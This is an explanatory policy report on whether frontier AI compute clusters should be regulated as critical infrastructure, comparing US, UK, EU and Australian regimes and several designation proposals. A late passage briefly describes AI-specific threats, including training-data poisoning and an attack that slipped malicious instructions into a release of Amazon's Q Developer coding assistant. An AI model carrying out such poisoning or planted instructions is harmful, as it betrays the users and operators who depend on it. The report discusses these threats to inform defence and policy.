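# Should frontier AI compute clusters be regulated as critical infrastructure?

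## What is a frontier AI compute cluster, and what does critical-infrastructure status do?

A frontier AI compute cluster is a very large group of AI chips that work together as one machine to train or run the most capable AI models. The biggest fill whole campuses of purpose-built data centres and need about as much electricity as a mid-sized city. Governments use the term "critical infrastructure" for systems whose loss would harm the nation, such as power grids and water supplies. Many governments have special laws and programmes to protect and oversee these systems, and those laws and programmes together are called a critical-infrastructure regime.

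The United States recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors, and AI is not one of them. Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, reported on a campaign to add it, which would give the industry access to "a range of federal services, tools and resources". Whether that is a good idea depends on which AI sites the status would cover and what it would change for them.

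### Chips, training and inference

An AI chip is a processor that does many calculations at the same time. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. Ordinary computer processors are far slower than GPUs at handling the volume of data that AI needs, according to the *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) from USCC, the congressional commission on US-China economic and security relations. Google designs its own type of AI chip, the tensor processing unit, for the large matrix calculations that make up most of the work in an AI model.

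An AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights, and training is the computation that sets them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes training as a process of several stages in which the weights change repeatedly in response to examples. In pre-training, which comes first and takes the most computing, the model picks up patterns from a huge body of data. Post-training then refines the result, for instance by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. All this can take weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model, with its weights fixed, to answer a question or do a task.

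A training run eventually finishes, while inference is an ongoing service with customers waiting for responses. Both depend on the model's weights, which are stored in a file that someone could steal. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying to train it.

A network turns a hall full of chips into a cluster. A large training job splits one calculation across all the chips, which have to exchange results constantly, so one bad connection can hold up the rest. According to *The Invisible Backbone*, a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), losing even 0.1 percent of data packets can stall a training run. *Infinite scale*, Microsoft's account of its Fairwater data centres, describes racks that each hold up to 72 Nvidia chips and draw about 140 kilowatts. Microsoft puts the racks on two storeys to shorten the cables between them, because at this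 scale the speed of light is a practical constraint. Hundreds of thousands of chips share a single network.

### How large the sites are

Companies seldom publish full specifications, so most published figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates them from building permits, company statements and satellite pictures of cooling equipment. Its estimates for the two Fairwater sites date from July 2026, and those for the other two sites below date from October and November.

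| Site | Computing capacity (H100-equivalents) | IT power | Capital cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 769,000 | 636 MW | $24.1 billion |
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin, now | 446,000 | 369 MW | $14.0 billion |
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin, projected for the second quarter of 2028 | 4,528,000 | 2,263 MW | $85.7 billion |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 818,000 | 1,037 MW | $39.3 billion |
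| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | $31.2 billion |

The Fairwater rows come from Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* and *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*, and the last two rows come from the changelog in Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*.

An H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a chip that newer models outperform. Epoch AI's *Methodology* calculates a site's total by dividing its theoretical peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, which is about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. Newer chips each count as more than one H100, so the number of physical chips is smaller than the table suggests. At 140 kilowatts and 72 chips per rack, Atlanta's 636 MW would power roughly 4,500 racks and 330,000 chips, each equivalent to a bit more than two H100s.

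IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment alone. Epoch AI's default assumption is that cooling and other overheads add 20 to 40 percent, which would put the Atlanta site's peak demand at roughly 760 to 890 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that a site's average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of its capacity.

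Epoch mostly calculates the figures in the cost column by multiplying IT power by $38 billion per gigawatt, so they aren't independent measurements. The power figures are also rough. They fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time, so Atlanta could plausibly be a 500 MW site or an 800 MW one.

Which cluster counts as the largest also depends on the measure. New Carlisle leads on power, but Abilene has about a quarter more computing capacity and uses a fifth less electricity, presumably because its chips are different. A law with a threshold in megawatts would rank the two in the opposite order from one with a threshold in computing capacity. The gap between the measures will probably widen, since Epoch expects Fairwater Wisconsin's computing capacity to grow tenfold by 2028 and its power about sixfold.

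Any fixed threshold would quickly become outdated. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that xAI's Colossus, the leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, needed about 300 MW, as much power as 250,000 households. Fairwater Atlanta now has twice that and is still not among the three largest sites by power. Epoch AI calculates that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

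Several companies can be involved in one site. The data-centre developer QTS built Fairwater Atlanta, Microsoft is the tenant and owns the chips, and OpenAI probably uses much of the computing. When Epoch AI lists an "owner", it means the owner of the chips, who may not own or operate the building. A government imposing a duty on "the operator" would have to decide which of the three companies it meant.

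### What the law counts as critical

The US definition of critical infrastructure comes from the Critical Infrastructures Protection Act, which Congress passed in October 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks. The definition, now in the U.S. Code's *Critical infrastructures protection* section, covers "systems and assets, whether physical or virtual, so vital to the United States" that losing them would have a "debilitating impact" on national security, economic security, public health or safety, or any combination of these.

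The test is whom the "incapacity or destruction" of a facility would harm, and how badly. A $24 billion campus is therefore not critical just because of its price or prestige. The wording fits theft poorly, because a spy who copies the model weights and leaves every machine running has, on a plain reading, neither incapacitated nor destroyed anything. Yet for some training sites, theft may be the more serious danger.

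The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes officials' difficulty in applying this definition. The Department of Homeland Security's first database of the country's critical assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, with additions including petting zoos and water parks. Later rules tightened the criteria. By May 2021 a shorter list held 1,404 assets, 88 of them in the top tier, but some of the people it was meant to help told auditors that it was of little use.

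Partly in response, US policy has moved some way from guarding particular assets towards keeping functions going. The newer approach aims to make no single asset matter very much, because something else can take over. CISA, the federal cyber and infrastructure security agency, took this approach when it listed 55 "national critical functions". Its definition of these functions covers "corruption" and "dysfunction" as well as disruption, which seems to include a sabotaged AI model that keeps running but gives bad answers, though it doesn't obviously include a stolen model.

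For AI, the two approaches lead to different policies. A government could put fences and guards around a campus, or it could make sure a hospital's software switches to another campus when the first one fails.

Designation, the official act that brings something under the regime, can also happen at different levels. The broadest level is the 16 sectors. In an April 2024 memorandum, the president told CISA to identify "systemically important entities", organisations that control infrastructure whose failure would cascade across the country. The asset lists name individual sites. Naming AI as a sector would not by itself put any company or cluster on the narrower lists.

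### The four questions for a new sector

In a report to the president, the Department of Homeland Security (2021) published CISA's framework for judging whether something deserves to be a sector. The original has five guiding questions. ARI merges the first two, and the shorter version is easier to use:

1. Is there a coherent sector, a collection of assets, systems or networks that provides a common function?
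2. Would its disruption be debilitating to security, the economy, public health or safety?
3. Is there a governance gap, with risks that existing rules and institutions don't fully address?
4. Would the members benefit from coordination beyond what they already have?

If the answer to every question is yes, CISA should recommend designation. But the department called the process "not a fixed algorithm", and the questions leave plenty of room for judgment. For example, they don't set a number of deaths or dollars at which a disruption becomes debilitating.

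In the same report, the department suggested that officials evaluate space and the bioeconomy as candidate sectors, but the 2024 memorandum included neither. According to ARI, senior officials said that space was already so embedded in other sectors that a separate one made little sense, and that the risks to the bioeconomy "were not unique enough". ARI argues that AI does qualify, because no existing regime matches its risks and because it faces unusual threats, such as the poisoning of training data and the theft of weights.

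The second half of that argument seems stronger than the first. Much of ARI's case rests on how deeply AI is embedded in government, finance, energy and software, which is uncomfortably close to the reason officials gave for leaving space out. How far existing regimes already cover AI data centres varies by country.

ARI's proposed AI sector has four components: model developers, computing facilities, chipmakers, and the platforms that deliver AI to customers. Compute clusters are only the second of these. Someone could reasonably think that clusters need special protection and the rest of the industry doesn't, or want the whole sector designated without believing that losing any one cluster would be a national emergency.

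The decision does not need a new act of Congress. The Secretary of Homeland Security must review the list of sectors at least every five years, and the president then has 180 days to accept or reject any recommended change, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the statute. The secretary has also acted directly, as when Jeh Johnson made elections a subsector of government services in 2017, according to Nextgov's *CISA Highlights Space, Bioeconomy as Possible New Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2022).

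### What designation can bring

Critical-infrastructure status can bring four things: duties, help, privileges and government powers. People who argue about designation often have different parts of this in mind, for example inspectors or a faster grid connection.

Duties are what the operator must do, such as meeting security standards or reporting incidents. The main US example is a 2022 law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which directs CISA to make certain companies in the critical sectors report cyberattacks and ransomware. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024, but in February 2026 the department was still arranging meetings to hear suggestions for making it less burdensome.

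The government, in turn, shares intelligence about threats with operators, supports them after an attack, and offers them free cyber and physical security services through CISA. Many sectors also have a centre where companies and officials pool what they know about risks.

Privileges put the operator ahead of other people, and might include priority for electricity, quicker permits or extra protection. They can arise from guidance that isn't binding, as happened on a small scale during the Covid-19 pandemic. In March 2020 CISA published advisory guidelines on which workers were essential to critical infrastructure, to help states decide whom to exempt from workplace closures. Some states wrote the guidelines into their own rules, giving them legal force, and businesses elsewhere cited them as authority for staying open. A more modest privilege, under federal law, is tougher sentencing guidelines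 for hackers who disrupt critical infrastructure.

The last part, government powers, lets officials inspect the operator's site, give the operator orders, or step in during an emergency. These powers are strong in the US electricity sector, where the Secretary of Energy can order operators of critical electric infrastructure to take specified measures during a declared grid security emergency. Equipment counts as critical there if losing it would "negatively affect" security, the economy, or public health or safety, which is a lower bar than in the 2001 Act. The secretary has full discretion in applying this test.

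A country's regime can have a great deal of one of the four parts and almost none of another. The energy secretary's powers and the sentencing rules each come from their own statute, so neither follows automatically when a president adds a sector to the list.

Critical-infrastructure status automatically brings mostly help and coordination. Each sector gets a Sector Risk Management Agency, a federal department that leads the government's work with it. The Department of Homeland Security's list of these agencies' duties uses verbs like assist, facilitate, support and recommend. An agency in this role can recommend security measures, but nothing on the list lets it compel a company to adopt them. Some of these agencies also regulate their sectors, but under other laws.

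The help has limits too. A 2021 law gave the lead agencies more to do, according to a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. HSToday reported that agency officials named voluntary company participation and little or no dedicated funding as obstacles to the work. In 2025 the Trump administration ended the legal framework that had let companies and officials discuss infrastructure risks in confidence. The Congressional Research Service noted in March 2026 that a replacement was under consideration. A newly designated AI sector might therefore get less help than an older sector did ten years ago.

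Critical-infrastructure status matters because other laws can apply to sectors that have it. ARI expects designation to bring AI companies under the 2022 incident-reporting law, and hopes the new lead agency would help to speed up permits and secure supply chains. But it asks Congress to act on enforceable security standards for AI data centres. That is probably the right reading of the law. A president alone can create the sector and the forum, but binding standards would generally need a statute.

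### Three illustrative sites

Since clusters differ so much in what they do and for whom, three invented sites will serve as test cases.

Site T is a training campus of about 600 MW. One company owns it, uses it only to train its own models, and sells no space or computing to anyone else. At Epoch's rate, it would cost about $23 billion. Fairwater Atlanta is similar in size but not in ownership. Meta's Prometheus is closer in ownership, since Epoch lists Meta as both the owner of the chips and their only user. If Site T goes offline, no outside customer notices that day, and the company can later restart the run from a saved copy, or checkpoint.

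Site I belongs to a cloud company and runs trained models for many customers, including hospitals and government agencies. It may be much smaller than Site T. Its customers may not know which building their answers come from, but they notice within seconds if it fails and nothing takes over.

Site M is a campus that shifts between training and inference, which makes it the hardest case to classify and possibly the most realistic. Microsoft says it built the Fairwater sites for training but also "with fungibility in mind", and it has connected them over a dedicated fibre network so that it can move different AI workloads across the system. Epoch warns against assuming that a data centre is busy with a single training run, since an operator can divide it among many jobs and users. Training itself has also become less uniform. Microsoft counts synthetic data generation as training, although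 it involves running an existing model to produce material for the next one, which is computationally inference.

A rule that depends on what a site is for would be hard to apply to Site M. An inspector could classify the building correctly in March, and the classification could be wrong by April with no change to the equipment. The owner also has to choose equipment before knowing what the chips will be doing on a given day. At Atlanta, Microsoft relied on a dependable grid connection and left out the usual on-site generators and backup batteries for the chips. That saving is reasonable for a training run but riskier if the same chips are serving a hospital when the power fails.

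## Do existing regimes already cover AI training and inference sites?

Existing regimes partly cover AI sites, and coverage depends more on how each law defines what it regulates than on what a site does. In the United States, it depends mostly on which company runs the site. In Britain, it will depend on the building's power supply, and in the European Union and Australia, mostly on whether the operator sells a service to someone else. Nearly every regime therefore covers Site I, the cloud company's inference site, but only some cover Site T, the training campus with no outside customers. Several of the most important rules are not yet in force.

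### United States: two sectors and an unclear boundary

American data centres do not have their own critical infrastructure sector. Mark Montgomery (2026), a retired rear admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told a House subcommittee in April that data centres and cloud infrastructure fall partly under the information technology (IT) sector and partly under communications. CISA leads the government's work with both sectors, so the owner of Site I already has a lead agency. CISA may be able to offer little help, however, since by its own assessment 40 percent of posts in its key mission areas were vacant.

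It's less obvious whether Site T belongs to either sector. The plans that describe the sectors are about a decade old and were written long before anyone built AI campuses on this scale. The latest public one for communications dates from 2015. Montgomery asked Congress to require CISA to explain where data centres and cloud infrastructure now fit. The natural reading is that a company that trains and sells AI models is an IT company, which would put its campus in the IT sector whether or not the campus has customers.

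The ambiguity is harmless until another law uses the list of sectors to decide who has obligations.

### The incident-reporting rule

The main law of that kind is the 2022 incident-reporting act, known as CIRCIA, but the rule that would put it into effect is not final. CISA missed a statutory deadline in October 2025, sent a final version to the White House on 1 October 2026, and was still waiting for approval on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. White House review can take up to 90 days, which would be until about the end of December (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*). The government has not published the final text (the law firm Wiley, *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*),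 so any account of whom the rule covers has to rely on the 2024 proposal.

To qualify under the proposal, an organisation must belong to one of the 16 sectors and either be too big to count as a small business or meet a criterion specific to its sector. The law firm Venable (2024) gives the example of software publishers, which belong to the IT sector and would qualify on size if their revenue exceeded $47 million. One of the IT sector's criteria is providing IT services to the federal government.

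The owner of Site T can spend $23 billion on a campus, so it is not a small business and would have to report if it counts as an IT company. The cloud company behind Site I would also have to report.

An incident with serious enough effects would count even if the affected systems were not themselves critical infrastructure. Fein and colleagues list four kinds of qualifying effect, including a substantial loss of confidentiality. If a spy copied the weights at Site T, the owner would probably have to tell CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had happened. CIRCIA therefore fits theft much better than the 2001 definition of critical infrastructure does, but it fits breakdowns worse because it covers only cyber incidents. If an accidental transformer fire took Site I offline for a week, the owner would not have to report it under CIRCIA.

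If this reading is right, large AI companies would get the reporting duty without the new sector that ARI proposes.

Site T could lose its coverage, though, because it may qualify only under the size test. More than 30,000 organisations, about a tenth of those the proposal would cover, qualify only because of their size, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2026). At CISA's town halls in June, many participants asked the agency to drop that test, and CISA did not commit either way. Without the test, Site T's owner would be covered only if it met one of the IT criteria. A lab that sells to federal agencies probably would, but one that sells only to consumers might not.

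Even at its broadest, CIRCIA would only require reports. If a company fails to report, CISA can ask it for information, then issue a subpoena, then refer the case to the Department of Justice. CISA can't use the rule to make the company install better locks or backup power.

### The White House technology list

In August 2026 the White House removed data centres from its list of critical and emerging technologies. That decision is separate from any decision about critical infrastructure, despite the similar name.

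The new list is the first since February 2024 and has 14 categories, down from 18. It drops data centres, advanced cloud services and high-performance storage from the computing category, and batteries and gas turbines from other categories, according to ServerNews' *ЦОД — это обыденность* (2026), a Russian-language report that draws on Tom's Hardware. AI keeps its own category. Officials use the list when they write export controls, review foreign investments, assess applications for research funding and set research priorities. ServerNews connects the changes to a policy of putting federal money where it complements private spending. Data centres would be an obvious cut under that policy, since private companies are already building them rapidly.

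The list doesn't determine the 16 critical infrastructure sectors. Data centres were on the 2024 version, but that didn't give them a lead agency, so they don't lose one by being removed. The removal also doesn't change who would have to report under CIRCIA. It is at most weak evidence of how the administration thinks about data centres, and it seems to concern research and trade more than protection.

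### United Kingdom: counting megawatts

The British government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. The ministerial statement, *Data and Digital Infrastructure* (Bryant, 2024), applied the designation to "physical data centres and cloud infrastructure" that support the digital economy, wording that seems broad enough to cover a training campus. Asked in writing in January 2026 whether the government regards large AI infrastructure as strategically important, the technology minister Kanishka Narayan cited the data-centre designation (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence and Data Centres*, 2026), so the government appears to treat AI campuses like other data centres.

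This designation mainly brings help. Another minister, Feryal Clark, described its effect as "greater government support" in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Data Centres* (2025). Binding duties for data centres would come from the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was not yet law at the start of December 2026. The House of Commons considered amendments from the House of Lords on 24 November, and the Lords were due to return to the bill on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Operators would have more time to prepare after the bill passes, because ministers intend to bring the provisions into force later through secondary legislation, as Gowling WLG's *Regulating data centres* explains. Britain's 2018 cybersecurity regulations already apply to cloud providers, so the company behind Site I has some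 duties today.

Clause 4 of the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) would regulate data centres as essential services. The ordinary threshold is a "rated IT load" (the maximum electrical power available to the computing equipment) of 1 MW. According to Foot Anstey's *Cyber Security & Resilience Bill*, the threshold is 10 MW for an "enterprise" site, which one organisation owns and operates only for its own business. Site T is an enterprise site, so the 10 MW threshold would apply to it.

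Both thresholds are very low by frontier standards. With racks that draw 140 kilowatts each, 1 MW runs about seven racks and 10 MW about seventy. At 600 MW, Site T is 60 times the higher threshold, so its owner couldn't avoid regulation by reserving the campus for its own use. Britain has about 2 GW of data-centre capacity in total (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026, *Data centres*), so one campus like Site T would add nearly a third. Site M's status wouldn't change when its operator switched from training to inference, because the power supply would stay the same.

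The megawatt test works less well for small sites, since an inference site with a 0.8 MW load could serve several hospitals and still fall below the threshold. Narayan told a Commons committee that the government uses capacity as a proxy for how essential a data centre is, and that the bill's separate rules on critical suppliers would partly cover smaller centres that supply essential services. The exchange is in Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026).

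In the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), one of Baroness Kidron's amendments takes a more direct route. It would let Ofcom, the communications regulator, bring a data centre of any size into the regime if an incident there would probably have a significant impact on the economy or daily life. Ofcom would have to consider the site's customers and its connections with essential services. This would suit Site I well. It would do little to bring in Site T, but that site is already far above the threshold.

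Kidron tabled another amendment to clarify whether the bill's definition of a digital service includes large language models and chatbots. If it doesn't, the government could regulate the building where a chatbot runs without regulating the chatbot as a service. A hospital that depends on the chatbot could lose it because of a bad software update, even if nothing went wrong at the building.

Both sites would have reporting duties, but the duties suit Site I better. Operators would send a first notice within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident and a fuller report within 72 hours, then warn the customers it had probably harmed. Site T has no outside customers to warn, but Business Quarter notes that operators would also have to report significant security incidents that haven't disrupted the service, which would seem to include the theft of model weights.

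Singapore has also chosen to regulate data centres directly. Under a law it passed in October 2026, about two-thirds of its 70 data centres will need licences (Lee, 2026, *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules*).

### European Union: the exemption for in-house sites

The EU's main cybersecurity law, the NIS2 directive of 2022, generally applies to medium-sized and larger companies in the sectors it lists, including providers of a "data centre service". Article 6 defines this as a service that covers structures for housing, connecting and running IT equipment that stores, processes and transports data, along with the power and cooling systems.

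Site T has the structures, but it may not provide a service. Recital 35, in the directive's explanatory preamble, excludes data centres that a company owns and operates for its own purposes. Recitals aren't binding as articles are, but courts use them to interpret the articles, and this one is consistent with the ordinary meaning of "service". The exclusion has no upper size limit, so Site T's 600 MW campus is exempt.

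NIS2 does apply to Site I's owner, because it sells cloud computing, which is another category in the directive. The owner must manage its security risks and give an early warning of significant incidents within 24 hours. Financial regulators have separate powers over some cloud firms that banks depend on.

The gap for training sites is narrower than it appears from Site T, because many companies train on equipment or in buildings owned by others. If QTS and Microsoft had made their Fairwater Atlanta arrangement in the EU, QTS would probably be providing a data centre service as the landlord, and NIS2 would apply to QTS even if Microsoft only trained models there. An identical campus could be exempt if the company using it owned the building.

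Whether NIS2 covers a training site also depends on the rest of the owner's business. A company that NIS2 covers must protect the systems it uses for its own operations as well as those it uses to serve customers. If the owner of Site T also sold cloud computing in Europe, NIS2 would probably cover its training systems too. A company that only trained models for its own use would have the strongest case that NIS2 doesn't apply to it at all.

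The exemption can also apply to inference. Suppose an AI lab uses its own data centre to run a chatbot for millions of paying subscribers. Nobody outside the lab buys space or computing in the building, so the site looks in-house under the data-centre definition. Coverage would then depend on whether the chatbot counts as a cloud computing service, which the directive defines in terms of on-demand remote access to a shared pool of computing resources. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether it does. Site I avoids this problem only because its owner is a cloud company.

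A second EU law, the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, deals mainly with hazards other than cyberattacks, such as sabotage and floods. National governments had until July 2026 to identify critical entities from among organisations whose failure would significantly disrupt an essential service. Providers of data centre services are eligible, but the directive uses the NIS2 definition, which excludes Site T. The directive adds little for Site I. Article 8 exempts digital infrastructure companies from most of the duties because NIS2 already requires them to manage physical risks to their systems.

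### Australia: whose data is it?

Under Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, as amended in 2021, whether a data storage or processing asset is critical depends on the customer and the customer's data. An asset is critical if the operator uses it wholly or primarily to provide a commercial service to a government body. It is also critical if the customer is responsible for other critical infrastructure, such as a major hospital, and the service involves "business critical data", which includes personal information about at least 20,000 people. In both cases, the asset is critical only if the operator knows it is using the asset in this way.

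Site I could qualify because it serves hospitals and government agencies, if running a model on their data counts as data processing, which it should on an ordinary reading. The word "primarily" is a bigger obstacle, because a large cloud site might serve several hospitals and still do most of its work for shops and games companies. Site M could gain or lose its status as its mix of work changed, a problem the British power threshold avoids.

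Site T doesn't qualify, however sensitive its training data is, because no one is buying a service. The model weights may be the most valuable data in the building, but they don't count either, because they belong to the operator and the test is about data the operator handles for others.

### Where the gap is

Laws built around services to customers cover Site I but can leave out Site T, most clearly in the EU and Australia. Britain is the strongest counterexample because any frontier campus would exceed the threshold in its bill, even the higher one for owner-occupied sites. In the US, whether Site T is covered depends on what the White House approves.

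But the EU and Australian laws distinguish companies that sell computing from companies that use their own, which only roughly matches the difference between inference and training. NIS2 can cover a rented training hall, while a lab's own chatbot site may fall outside it. A government could cover Site T with a power threshold that includes owner-occupied sites, without mentioning AI or training.

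| Regime and status | Site T: own training | Site I: cloud inference | Site M: mixed use |
|---|---|---|---|
| US IT and communications sectors, existing | Probably, through IT | Yes | Probably |
| US CIRCIA rule, 2024 proposal, not final | Probably, through the owner's size | Yes | Probably |
| UK 2024 designation, existing | Probably | Yes | Probably |
| UK bill, not yet law | Yes, above 10 MW | Yes, from 1 MW | Yes |
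| EU NIS2 directive, adopted 2022 | No, unless the owner is covered for other business | Yes | Yes, if it sells computing |
| EU Critical Entities Resilience Directive, adopted 2022 | No | If a government selects the operator, with few duties | As for Site I, if it sells computing |
| Australia's 2018 Act, as amended in 2021 | No | If it mainly serves government or critical infrastructure | Depends on its main use |

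## Who wants AI compute designated, who doubts it, and what would change?

Americans who want AI designated agree that today's partial coverage is inadequate, but they disagree about what to designate. Some want a sector for large data centres, some would include cloud providers, and others would cover the whole AI industry. The government could also add individual companies to existing sectors. Sceptics doubt that AI needs its own sector, or that CISA has the staff to run one.

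### What each proposal would designate

*Securing the Stack* (2026), from the American Security Project, a national-security think tank, makes the narrowest proposal for a new sector. It recommends making AI data centres the 17th sector, with CISA as the lead agency. To limit the sector to the biggest sites, it uses the threshold of more than 100 MW of new power from Executive Order 14318, a 2025 order on faster permits for AI facilities. The order treats training and inference alike.

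Site T, at 600 MW, would easily qualify, but Site I might not. That's odd, because the think tank's main concern is "continuity of compute", which means keeping AI systems running when government agencies and infrastructure operators depend on them. Of the two, only Site I provides that kind of service. A size threshold would make more sense if the main worry were theft, since the most expensive training sites probably hold the weights that spies most want.

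The American Security Project also points out that no federal rule requires background checks for people with access to AI data centres. It blames the lack of a dedicated sector, and says lead agencies have authority to set minimum security requirements. This overstates what sector status does. Even if the president created the sector, data centres would still have no vetting rule without a separate law.

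Montgomery, the retired admiral, suggested to Congress in April a somewhat broader sector that would combine data centres with cloud providers, because largely the same companies own both, according to CyberScoop's *Congress, industry ponder government posture for protecting data centers*. Site I would belong to this sector whether classed as a data centre or as part of a cloud provider, and Site T presumably would as a data centre.

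ARI wants the broadest sector, the whole AI industry. It would include some outside infrastructure that companies build specifically for AI, such as power plants on data centre campuses and the fibre between AI data centres. Both test sites would be in this sector, along with many businesses that don't run a cluster.

Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, told Johnson that a system of councils launched in July lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors, so no new sector would be needed. An added company would probably get a seat on its sector's council, but not a legal status that comes with duties.

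GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure* reports that CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, wants the agency to think less about whole sectors and more about "crown jewels", the systems whose loss would do the most damage. He regards AI as a product of infrastructure rather than infrastructure itself, but he said that "the things that go into AI and make it work are probably critical", such as data centres and communications. He therefore seems more inclined to protect clusters than to designate the AI industry. His test would favour Site I, because the public would feel its loss sooner.

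| Proposal | Site T: own training | Site I: cloud inference | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large AI data centres as a sector (American Security Project) | Yes | Only if it is big enough | The president |
| Data centres and cloud as a sector (Montgomery, in spoken evidence) | Probably | Yes | The president or Congress |
| The whole AI industry as a sector (ARI) | Yes | Yes | The president |
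| Individual companies added to existing sectors (Hayden's account) | If CISA chooses its owner | If CISA chooses its owner | CISA's director |
| Priority for the most important assets (Andersen) | Less likely | More likely | CISA |

### The hearing of 29 April 2026

Members of Congress discussed the idea at a hearing of the House Homeland Security subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure protection, held weeks after Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the Gulf. The chairman, Andy Ogles, complained that the current framework didn't make clear which agency should study the risk, work with the industry, or lead the response to an attack. Two other members, Vince Fong and LaMonica McIver, asked the four witnesses how the federal government should protect data centres.

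Montgomery chose the combined sector in his answer, but he had been more cautious in his written testimony. There he recommends only that Congress require CISA to assess where data centres and cloud infrastructure fit within the current sectors, which would help Congress judge "whether stronger support is needed". His preceding recommendation asks Congress to make space systems the 17th sector, with NASA in the lead, so he was willing to request a new sector in writing but did not request one for data centres. Supporters can fairly cite him as sympathetic, but he called for a data-centre sector in reply to a question, not in his six prepared recommendations.

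Robert Mayer of USTelecom, a telecommunications trade group, saw a benefit in having data centres work together "as a unique coordinating council", a body through which an industry's companies meet with officials. This would be a smaller step than making data centres a new critical infrastructure sector.

Samuel Visner, who chairs a body that shares information about threats to space systems, agreed with Montgomery. He said finding a way to treat data centres as critical infrastructure was "sine qua non, absolutely necessary". Nobody else that day was as emphatic, but he left open whether data centres need their own sector. His prepared statement was about space and mentioned data centres only as a service that companies might one day run in orbit.

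Scott Algeier runs the equivalent body for the IT industry, the Information Technology Information Sharing and Analysis Center. He told the panel that data centres "are integrated already into the critical infrastructure discussions", and that his organisation had set up a special interest group for data-centre providers.

Accounts of Algeier's position conflict. MeriTalk reported that all the witnesses said yes when Fong asked whether Congress should copy Britain's designations, while CyberScoop reported that Algeier took no position on a separate designation. His quoted words fit CyberScoop's account better, because he was describing arrangements that already exist.

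His point is a serious objection to creating a new sector. If data-centre companies already exchange warnings through the IT sector, supporters need to explain what another sector would add. But the objection is weaker for Site T than for Site I, because a group for data-centre providers may not include a company that uses its campus only for its own work.

### ARI's case and the four questions

ARI makes the most detailed argument for designation. It answers the four questions in CISA's framework for new sectors, some more convincingly than others.

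The breadth of its proposal makes the first question, on coherence, harder to answer. A chip factory, a chatbot and a power plant on a data-centre campus don't obviously serve a common function. Clusters alone would meet a coherence test more easily, since they all provide computing.

Much of ARI's evidence on whether a disruption would be debilitating is about how widely people use AI. It cites a 2024 Ernst & Young survey in which 64 percent of federal employees and 51 percent of state and local employees reported using AI applications daily or several times a week. Frequent use doesn't show what would stop working if the applications disappeared for a day. The survey is also evidence about inference, and is of almost no use for estimating the harm from losing Site T.

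The third question is about gaps in governance. ARI argues that a lab has commercial reasons to protect its own property, but that its protection "stops at the firm's perimeter". This seems right, since the owner of Site T can guard the campus but not the substation down the road or the fibre-optic cable beneath it. The substation and cable already belong to the energy and communications sectors, though, so the gap may be in how three sets of companies and agencies work together. A new AI sector might improve that coordination, but so might a joint group drawn from the existing sectors.

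Whether coordination would benefit the members depends on what they can already get without designation, and the new councils may have changed that.

### Are AI's risks distinct enough?

Although distinctness isn't one of the four questions, ARI needs to show that AI's risks are distinct because officials declined to designate the bioeconomy in 2024 on the ground that its risks weren't unusual enough. ARI names four hazards "without parallels in other sectors": poisoned training data, stolen model weights, distillation (training a rival model on another model's answers), and the dependence of many products on a few models.

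Poisoning is the strongest candidate for a new kind of threat. When someone tampers with ordinary software, investigators can look for the malicious code. A poisoned model may behave normally almost all the time, and no individual weight looks wrong. But ARI's most detailed example is an attack on the software supply chain, which the IT sector already deals with. In July 2025 an attacker slipped malicious instructions into an official release of Amazon's Q Developer, a coding assistant with 964,000 installations, without needing to touch the model's training data. Only a syntax error stopped the instructions from running.

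Weight theft looks less distinctive, because foreign spies steal valuable secrets from many industries. Weights are unusual in that one file can hold the result of billions of dollars of work. That's a good reason for better security, but it's less clear why it requires a separate sector.

Distillation is a poor reason to designate clusters in particular, because the attacker sends questions through the normal customer interface, where fences and backup generators make no difference. The government has also responded to it without any designation. In April 2026 the White House science office told agencies to share information about distillation campaigns with companies.

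Dependence on a few suppliers isn't peculiar to AI either, as the cloud market shows.

Officials turned down space at the same time, and that decision is the harder precedent for ARI. In 2023 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission 2.0, a successor to a commission that Congress set up, gave four reasons for designating space systems: adversaries had attacked and spied on them, other sectors depended on them, they had unique physical and technical characteristics, and many of their ground facilities were abroad. The first three closely resemble ARI's case for AI, but they weren't enough to get space designated.

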